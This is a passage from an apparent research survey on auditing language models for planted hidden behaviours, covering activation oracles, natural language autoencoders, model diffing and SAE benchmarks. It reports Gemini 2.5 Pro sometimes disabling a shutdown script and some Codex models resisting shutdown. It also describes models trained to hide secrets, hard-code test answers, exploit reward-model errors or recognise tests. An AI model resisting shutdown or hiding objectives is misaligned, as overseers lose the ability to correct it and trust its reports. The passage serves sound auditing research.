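To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on such tests but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe three causes of this tool-to-agent gap.

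**Agents don't use the tool enough, or use it badly.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On document-trained models where scaffolded text completion reliably exposed the behaviour, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

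**Noisy output distracts auditing agents.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which other agents almost never raised. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

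**Recognising a clue is easier than forming the right hypothesis.** With the model that hard-codes answers to test cases, the clue from the SAE was obvious only to someone who already knew the behaviour, and the agents missed it. Agents also missed a clue without interpretability tools, when Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents took it for sycophancy.

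The third cause means that tests without an agent can overstate how informative a tool is, because the judge has hindsight, so part of the gap may lie in the tools rather than the agents. But presentation also matters a great deal, since the scaffolded tools use the same basic methods as the plain ones and raise success by 17 to 23 points. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model.

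### Activation oracles

An activation oracle produces sentences instead of a list of features, which should leave the agent with less to work out. It is a language model trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. It receives the activations at placeholder tokens in its own prompt:

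$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $v_i$ is an activation from the audited model and $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The fraction rescales $v_i$ so that both have the same length, which lets one oracle handle activations from different layers. Training took 90 hours of processor time for Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor can then ask new questions without further training.

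*Activation Oracles* tested this on four audit tasks. Three used the secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*:

- On the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.
- On the encoded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.
- On the user's gender, it also beat the earlier internal methods.

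The fourth task was to work out what harmful advice a model had learned to give, by comparing it with the original model. The oracle tied with an existing method that needed tuning for each task.

The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of the four tasks. They did much worse than prompting on the encoded instruction, reaching 59%, compared with over 90% for prompting in the original study.

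An oracle might also do well by reconstructing the text near the activations and reasoning about that. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave the oracle only activations from "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked it about facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 35%. The oracles can recover some information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers on this test were wrong.

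*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses a more direct control. It gives an oracle activations from the same tokens preceded by two different texts and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that only read back the tokens would give the same answer both times.

Wrong answers are a practical problem because the oracles don't learn to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier study by Jakkli and colleagues, which found that half of the oracles' free-form answers were too generic to check. As a partial remedy, the 2026 paper ranks answers by the probability the oracle gave them, so that an auditor can check the most confident ones first. Correct answers tended to rank above incorrect ones, with an AUROC above 0.66 for every oracle tested. The ranking saves some checking but leaves many confident mistakes near the top.

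### Natural language autoencoders and invented content

An auditor's question can suggest an answer to an oracle. If the auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, the oracle could plausibly guess "yes" even if the activations contain no such belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10% in either direction. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because they describe an activation without needing a question. They were also the tool that helped an agent without training data in the repeat of the hidden-objective game.

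To measure how often the descriptions contain invented content, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean history, for instance, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

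The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so an auditor can't rely on this to check a particular sentence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users of these tools nevertheless apply the reconstruction score as their main criterion.

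Claims about what the model believes can't be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such claims change when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response if the description of any token mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, this happened in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten, the model's own responses never mentioned one. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% on ordinary conversations with users. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

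This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something about recognising tests, but it's unclear whether they are the best way to detect it. Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The researchers object that the model could work out the answer only when asked, or could lie, but they don't report how well asking works.

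*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes tests that resemble audits more closely. In one, Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore held information that the model couldn't report when asked.

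But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did far better than Qwen did with either input. The obvious baseline for an auditor who wants to know who wrote a text is to give it to a better model, and using the descriptions works less well. That baseline isn't available when the model under audit is already the strongest one, or when the secret isn't in the text.

In another test, a judge used a description of Qwen's activations to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. The judge had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change when they removed the mark. Neither longer training nor an improved design raised the score after the first 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about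 what a model would have done in other circumstances.

As training continued, the descriptions' scores on two tests rose and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. The tests were identifying a book's period and naming a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer. A description can help reconstruction by repeating parts of the text, which may leave less room for information an auditor needs. Choosing the version with the best reconstruction score would therefore have meant using a worse tool for these tasks.

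Invented content was easier to reduce. For the last 50 steps of training, a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The judge could check only claims that the text supported or contradicted. Those claims became substantially more accurate, but it is still unclear whether claims about the model's reasoning did. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

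### Comparing two models

An auditor often has an earlier version of the model and can look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this using only the models' answers. Both methods start with the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations.

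In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence. In the SAE method, another model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers become the candidates. A language model then relabels these features and turns them into sentences. The SAE never processes the activations of the two models being compared, so this tests features as a way to analyse text.

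A judge model checked every claimed difference on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it decided whether the behaviour was present and, if so, which model showed it more. If $n_+$ is the number of prompts where the claim named the right model, $n_-$ the number where it named the wrong one, and $n$ the total, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

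Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the right model into a single score, $(n_+ - n_-)/n$. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare but serious behaviour would want the first, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

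The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy in all three comparisons, but they described the differences in different ways:

| Models compared | Simpler method | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice; much shorter answers | Overconfident solutions; aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume the user is a woman | Invented facts; missed the assumption | Odd patterns at the end of texts; missed the assumption |
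| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables to organise information | More vertical bars and hyphens; more mathematical notation |

"More vertical bars and hyphens" correctly describes tables, but a reader has to work out that it refers to them. In most cases, the simpler method also had more of its claims confirmed on the data that produced them. The SAE method detected the extra mathematical notation more directly, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with formulas had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%.

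Both methods missed the assumption about gender because it rarely showed in the answers. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it, and even those seldom did. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. In cases like this, one would expect features or activation oracles to be worth the effort.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and had a natural language autoencoder describe the result. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need a response from the model or a prompt that triggered the behaviour. The method was better at detecting models trained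 on harmful advice than a baseline without access to internals, but it didn't beat the best existing methods for comparing models.

Two further methods appear in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tested them on AuditBench. One works on the change in the model's weights, $\Delta W$. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts, ordered by size, and the method keeps only the largest:

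$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top \;\approx\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

If training has concentrated the planted behaviour in that part, removing the rest should make the behaviour stand out. This method substantially improved on earlier results for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for conversation-trained ones. The other method needs no access to the weights. It favours words to which the retrained model gives a higher probability than a reference model does, including words the retrained model would normally almost never write. It performed as well as the first method, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original model as the reference.

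In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 retrained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a single small set of extra weights that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add these weights to a new version and ask it what it has learned. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that uses activations.

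The adapter's tests appear to have used the models from before the correction. Scaffolded text completion has since reached 58.0% on the corrected models, so the adapter may no longer have a clear lead. The adapter also makes false reports. It mentioned hidden abilities in 33.0% of its responses on two models trained to hide them, but also in 15.8% of its responses on AuditBench models that weren't hiding any. On the Llama version of the model that exploits reward-model errors, it revealed 16 of the 52 errors, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the model's underlying objective.

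The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already in the original model. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses when Shenoy and colleagues planted them after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were there from the start. Direct questioning had never revealed either behaviour, so even the lower rates could help an auditor. But a developer auditing a new model may have no earlier version known to be free of the problem, and comparing two models that share a behaviour won't reveal it.

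## Can the test accept a false finding or reject a true one?

A usefulness test can go wrong in two ways. In a false acceptance, using the finding improves the result although its claim about the model is false. In a false rejection, the claim is true but the result doesn't improve. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often each error happens:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

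Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all findings are true and that true findings pass 80% of the time. If false findings pass 10% of the time, a finding that passes has an 89% chance of being true. If false findings pass 70% of the time, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the test.

The first number in the formula also matters, because language models can write findings in bulk. If only 20 of 1,000 findings are true, about 16 true ones will pass, along with 98 false ones at the lower error rate, so about six out of seven accepted findings would be false.

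*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a false finding in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations appear to carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes some of these errors, but not those where the effect is well above chance and yet no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with the same method's result on a randomised system.

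### Random dictionaries that nearly pass

Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison for SAEs. They began with artificial activations, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. They created 3,200 random directions and combined about 20 of them at a time to make each activation, a list of 100 numbers. Each SAE had 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity, so it could in principle have learned every true direction exactly. For each true direction, they found the closest direction in the SAE by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

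When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This can happen partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rarer features, and an auditor may well care most about one of those.

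On real activations, the team used the partly random SAEs that served as controls for whole dictionaries. The headline comparison takes the best random version for each measure, which hides how much the versions differ. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
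| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No random version does well on everything. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, with only three training runs per version. Training the directions does help, so it's a little too strong to say that the random versions match ordinary SAEs.

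But fully training the SAE helps surprisingly little. On the probing tasks, where guessing scores 0.5, a single feature from the ordinary SAE scores 0.72, and one from the SAE with fixed random directions scores 0.69. The random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations, so they carried some information about the data. Explanation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the version with directions kept near their starting values. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

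Korznikov and colleagues explain the probing result by noting that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and that the test uses labelled examples to pick the best ones. The feature it picks may be a good detector of the concept, but a dictionary of random directions would have contained one nearly as good.

The editing measure can also give a score well above zero to an SAE that has learned nothing. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, one random version of the SAE explained none of the variance, and its probes did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, barely below the ordinary SAE's 0.527. The score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

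Some measures distinguish learned features from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The paper's own measures gave much lower scores to the untrained SAE and the random activations, but one existing measure scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

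### Success for the wrong reason

A finding can also pass because the intervention works for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

A toy version needs only two activations. The first, $x_1$, is 1 when a text contains some concept and 0 otherwise, but the later layers ignore it. The second, $x_2$, is always 0 in ordinary text, but the later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher proposes that the model represents the concept along the direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. To test this, the researcher takes a text without the concept, with activations $(0,0)$, and copies in the amount of $d$ from a text with the concept, $(1,0)$:

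$$x' = (0,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot d\,\big]\,d = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Now $x_2$ is 0.5 and the output changes, so the test seems to confirm the proposal. But the model never used $x_2$ to pass on the concept until the researcher put a signal there. Someone can still steer the model with this direction, but the proposal is false as an account of how the model works. Comparing the edit with a random direction might not reveal the mistake, but changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately would.

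Success on a task can also depend on a quirk of the task. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. If, say, 90% of the lies in the benchmark came with an admission but only 5% did in real use, the share of lies it catches would drop from 90% to 5%. Held-out data from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would contain the same kind of admissions.

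The test becomes more likely to accept a false finding the longer researchers optimise for one task. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how the task could diverge from the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. An agent that generates and tests thousands of findings against one benchmark could find the benchmark's quirks much faster than a person would.

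### How a true finding can fail

A true finding can fail the test because of its label, the rule that selects the feature, or the agent that uses it. Each has caused failures. AxBench's machine-written labels often pointed to poor detectors, input-based selection missed features that steer well, and AuditBench's agents overlooked good clues.

These losses multiply. Suppose the label is good enough 70% of the time, the rule then picks the feature 50% of the time, and the agent then uses it 40% of the time. The finding affects only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14% of the runs. If it raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in those runs, the measured gain is about 4 points. If the success rate without the finding is 16%, researchers would need about 670 runs with the finding and 670 without it for a gain of that size to be twice its standard error. Most of the experiments described so far would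 not have detected a gain this small.

Models can also have redundant parts. Suppose two parts of a model each detect harmful requests, and the model refuses if either does. If researchers removed only one, the model would still refuse, so a test based on removal would reject the true finding that the model uses that part. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that such redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even though the model relies on it. Removing both parts would show their role, but researchers would first have to know about the second one.

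Some tasks leave no room for improvement. On the unfamiliar data in Smith and colleagues' study of harmful requests, the linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, so the most that any rival could gain was

$$1 - 0.999 = 0.001$$

A perfect detector would have passed by a very small margin, and one that removed half of the remaining errors would have gained 0.0005.

This ceiling can't explain why the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, rather than tying with it. This result is evidence that these features were a poor choice for this task. The experiment couldn't show whether SAE features would help on a harder task, where the linear probe makes more mistakes.

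Near-perfect probe accuracy can also hide differences in quality between SAEs. In Chanin's tests on artificial activations, probes with 16 features detected individual concepts with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. The SAEs' true quality, measured by how closely their directions matched the real ones, still ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Are the benchmarks themselves reliable?

Researchers might blame a finding for a failure that comes from the measure. Chanin checked six measures from SAEBench in three ways.

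1. **Repeated runs.** Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any variation had to be noise.
2. **Known answers.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features, then checked whether the measures ranked them by true quality.
3. **Progress in training.** Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A measure that falls as an SAE learns is probably tracking something other than quality.

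The first check gives the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, it is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $t_{0.025,\,4}$ is a constant (about 2.78) that allows for having only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
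|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (5 features) | 0.800 | 0.008 | Not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets (5 features) | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and number of features |
| RAVEL, which tests edits to single facts | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real model |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
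| Spurious correlation removal (500 features) | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (500 features) | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

The last two measures in the table, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, have serious problems. With 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Targeted probe perturbation had no relationship with true quality at its usual setting of 10 features. With 500, its correlation with true quality was even higher (0.71) for concepts that the SAEs were too small to have learned, so it was apparently measuring something other than true quality.

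Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions and the right activity on every input. At the usual setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is a clear false rejection, and it casts doubt on some earlier conclusions, including the SAEBench result that larger dictionaries became worse at removing spurious correlations. Chanin recommends using neither measure.

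Sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure. Chanin attributes this to the large number of datasets and to more careful tuning of the probes. Even this measure did not reliably detect small differences, such as those between SAEs of the same design that differ in one setting. For several other measures, repeating the training with three different seeds gave a different winner each time.

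These checks can't show whether a measure is accurate for a real model. Chanin's training comparisons used only Gemma 2 2B, and the artificial activations can't be used to test explanation scores or RAVEL. A measure can also give repeatable results and still be easy to score well on. Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones on the smaller version of sparse probing, and one of them matched ordinary ones on RAVEL.

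### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Researchers may also have been testing features on the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs do poorly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but do well for finding out which concepts matter.

They argue that SAEs are less useful for known concepts because an SAE loses information that a probe can use, and a chatbot already follows instructions to mention a concept. SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts because, unlike a probe or a prompt, an SAE produces a list of concepts that nobody has thought of, and the list is short enough to search.

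Their main example is a method for explaining what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model and counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

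In another example, from a study of how a model writes rhymes, a line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the next line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. The next line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis about headlines, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks. They no longer need the feature, so it doesn't matter if it was inactive on half of the relevant headlines. If 15 of 20 hypotheses turn out to be wrong, researchers lose only the effort of 15 checks. That error rate would be much harder to accept in a detector, where three out of four alarms would be false.

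The distinction fits the probing results, where linear probes trained on labelled examples usually performed best, and the AxBench steering results, where a prompt that named the concept performed best. It fits the audits poorly, because finding a hidden behaviour is discovery, yet SAE features helped little on average. In the first auditing game, ordinary document search found the same planted texts.

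Direct tests of discovery also gave mixed results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to describe how language models' answers differ. The SAE method produced valid hypotheses more often than methods based only on a language model when comparing several models at once, possibly because those methods lose detail when they summarise or group differences. But a hypothesis counted as valid if the behaviour was just over one percentage point more common in one model, which is a low threshold. On pairs of models the methods did about equally well, and Kempf and colleagues got the same result with an improved language-model baseline.

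Studies of discovery can also fail to count real differences that a method misses. Kempf and colleagues point out that their scores cover only the differences a method reports. Counting the missed ones requires planted behaviours, as in the audits, and so far tests with planted behaviours have supported SAEs less than open-ended searches have.

I think Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs' losses at detection or steering are weak evidence about how useful they are for discovery. But they drew this distinction after most of the results were known, so the fact that it fits those results is only weak support for it. They don't claim that it explains everything, and they acknowledge that SAEs have begun to do better on known concepts. The case for using SAEs for discovery would be much stronger if their features beat good language-model baselines at finding behaviours that someone else had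 planted.

### How to read a pass and a failure

Passing the test on held-out data is good evidence that a finding helps with that task when used in that way. But it gives little support to the finding's claim about the model if random directions or shuffled labels do nearly as well. If they fail, and the finding also helps on a second task with different quirks, luck and overfitting are unlikely to explain the results. Even then, a claim about how the model normally works needs evidence from the model's ordinary behaviour, because an edit to the model can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

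When a finding fails the test, researchers can check whether a true finding could have passed by using a positive control, meaning a finding they already know to be correct. In an audit with a planted behaviour, for example, they could give the agent an accurate clue in the same format as the tool's output. If the agent still fails, the problem is the agent or the format, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about the tool. The baseline's score shows whether there was any room to improve.

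How much a failure counts against a finding depends on how often true findings pass. Suppose a finding is as likely to be true as false before the test, and false findings pass 5% of the time. If true findings pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the finding is true from 50% to about 10%. If they pass only 20% of the time, a failure lowers it to 46%, which is too small a drop to justify discarding the finding.

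## Should usefulness be a requirement or one kind of evidence?

If every finding had to pass a usefulness test, researchers would discard some true findings and accept some false ones. They disagree about whether the benefits of such a requirement outweigh these errors. Much of their argument is about which projects to work on, and a standard that works for choosing projects may not work for deciding which findings to believe.

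### Google DeepMind's case for judging by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes the strictest position. In December 2025, it announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It doesn't ask others to stop, but it thinks the field should judge even reverse-engineering work by its results on tasks.

The team's main evidence is its own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it tried to improve how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. It found better designs, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and the team couldn't say how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

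The team learned far more from tasks, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) disappointed at probing and unlearning but did well at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. It still considered SAEs useful, but not enough to justify the field's investment in them. It doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without the tasks.

This is a good argument for using tasks to decide where to spend a year of research, but a weaker one for rejecting a particular finding, because a feature's label can be correct even if the SAE it came from performs worse than a probe. The argument also shows only that reconstruction error was a poor guide, and there are other ways to measure understanding.

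Anyone who makes usefulness a requirement must also decide how strong the baselines should be. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks distinguishes a fair fight from a no-holds-barred contest, in which the baselines may also use newly collected data. The demonstration of SHIFT, which removes gender from a profession classifier, was a fair fight. Marks expects SHIFT to lose a no-holds-barred contest because someone could create data that separates gender from profession. Marks thinks a fair fight provides most of the validation, even on a toy problem, and wants more researchers, though not all, to attempt one.

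### Why a correct prediction is a lower bar

Google DeepMind wants new methods to beat the baselines, but it only requires projects that contribute understanding to yield a non-trivial prediction that comes true.

For example, in one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, telling it that shutdown took absolute precedence should stop the behaviour, and with that instruction the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

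In another project, researchers found SAE features that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They predicted that steering with these features would change whether the model answered a question or said it didn't know, and it did. This alone would be weak evidence, since steering along many directions could disturb such answers. Google DeepMind finds it more convincing because the researchers found the features without reference to whether the model refused to answer.

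This standard is weaker than usefulness because the prediction doesn't have to improve anything, and nobody has to check whether a simpler method would have predicted the same thing. A finding that beats the baselines has already met this weaker standard, since someone correctly predicted that using it would help. But a finding can also meet it without being compared with any other method, as the shutdown explanation did.

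The lower standard applies less often than it might seem, because a finding offered as evidence that a method works has to meet the higher one. The Google DeepMind team thinks that most insights into today's models are not directly useful for safety, because future models will differ too much, and that they are valuable mainly for showing which methods work. The team values even its own result about known and unknown names more as evidence that SAEs help with discovery than for what it revealed about the model.

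### Testing only at the end

The same Google DeepMind post describes the approach of Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic. He finds tasks helpful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. His team picks an interesting question, tries many methods and follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Often, but not always, it can then turn the insight into a practical task.

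The work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Choosing the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have spoiled the result, because the team wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The team could safely optimise for suppressing that suspicion, but this wasn't enough guidance. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail anyone, so the team had to keep exploring.

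Researchers studying the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. Only then could they ask a practical question, such as whether strengthening this direction makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have made no progress if it had started from a task.

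Google DeepMind uses a time limit to prevent aimless exploration. Its researchers aim to explore for two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found. If they can't find one, they either extend the limit once or move on. The assistant project would probably have broken this rule. Google DeepMind considers the exception justified because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

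That may be right, but the evidence consists of projects that succeeded. Judging whether long exploration is worthwhile also requires knowing how many such projects produced nothing.

The two positions differ less than they seem to on which findings to accept. Both allow researchers to find something by any route and test it afterwards. They disagree mainly about how long researchers should continue without a test, which matters less when an AI system can do a month's worth of exploration at low cost.

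### Discoveries with no foreseeable use

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a reader named Richard objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Researchers who consider only work they expect to be useful within ten years might never attempt anything comparable.

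Another commenter, Rohin, replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the curious researchers who turned out to be right. Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should pursue it, but suspects that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

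David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, makes a similar case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Galileo. Galileo used his telescope to show the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hoping to settle a serious question about the solar system, and Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others.

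The story also supports a kind of usefulness test. Before Galileo looked at Jupiter, he had used the telescope to look at distant ships, and anyone could confirm what it showed by waiting for them to arrive. Passing this practical test gave people some reason to trust what the telescope showed in the sky, whether or not Jupiter's moons were themselves useful.

In interpretability, induction heads are an example of a finding whose use came later. These are attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it and copying what came next. Researchers described them in 2021 and 2022. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) reports that this work directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model published later. In 2022, the finding would probably have failed a usefulness test, although it could have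 passed a test of its predictions.

Orgad and colleagues want the field to make practical value a core criterion, but they don't require it of every study, and they consider exploratory work essential. They rate a study on how precisely it specifies what someone should do with the insight and how strong its evidence is that doing so works. Others can still build on a study that rates low on both.

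A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggests another exception, which would let researchers continue without a practical task if they explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. This seems sensible for a few human projects, but it would be a poor rule for AI-generated findings because a language model can write a plausible justification for each of them.

### Measuring understanding directly

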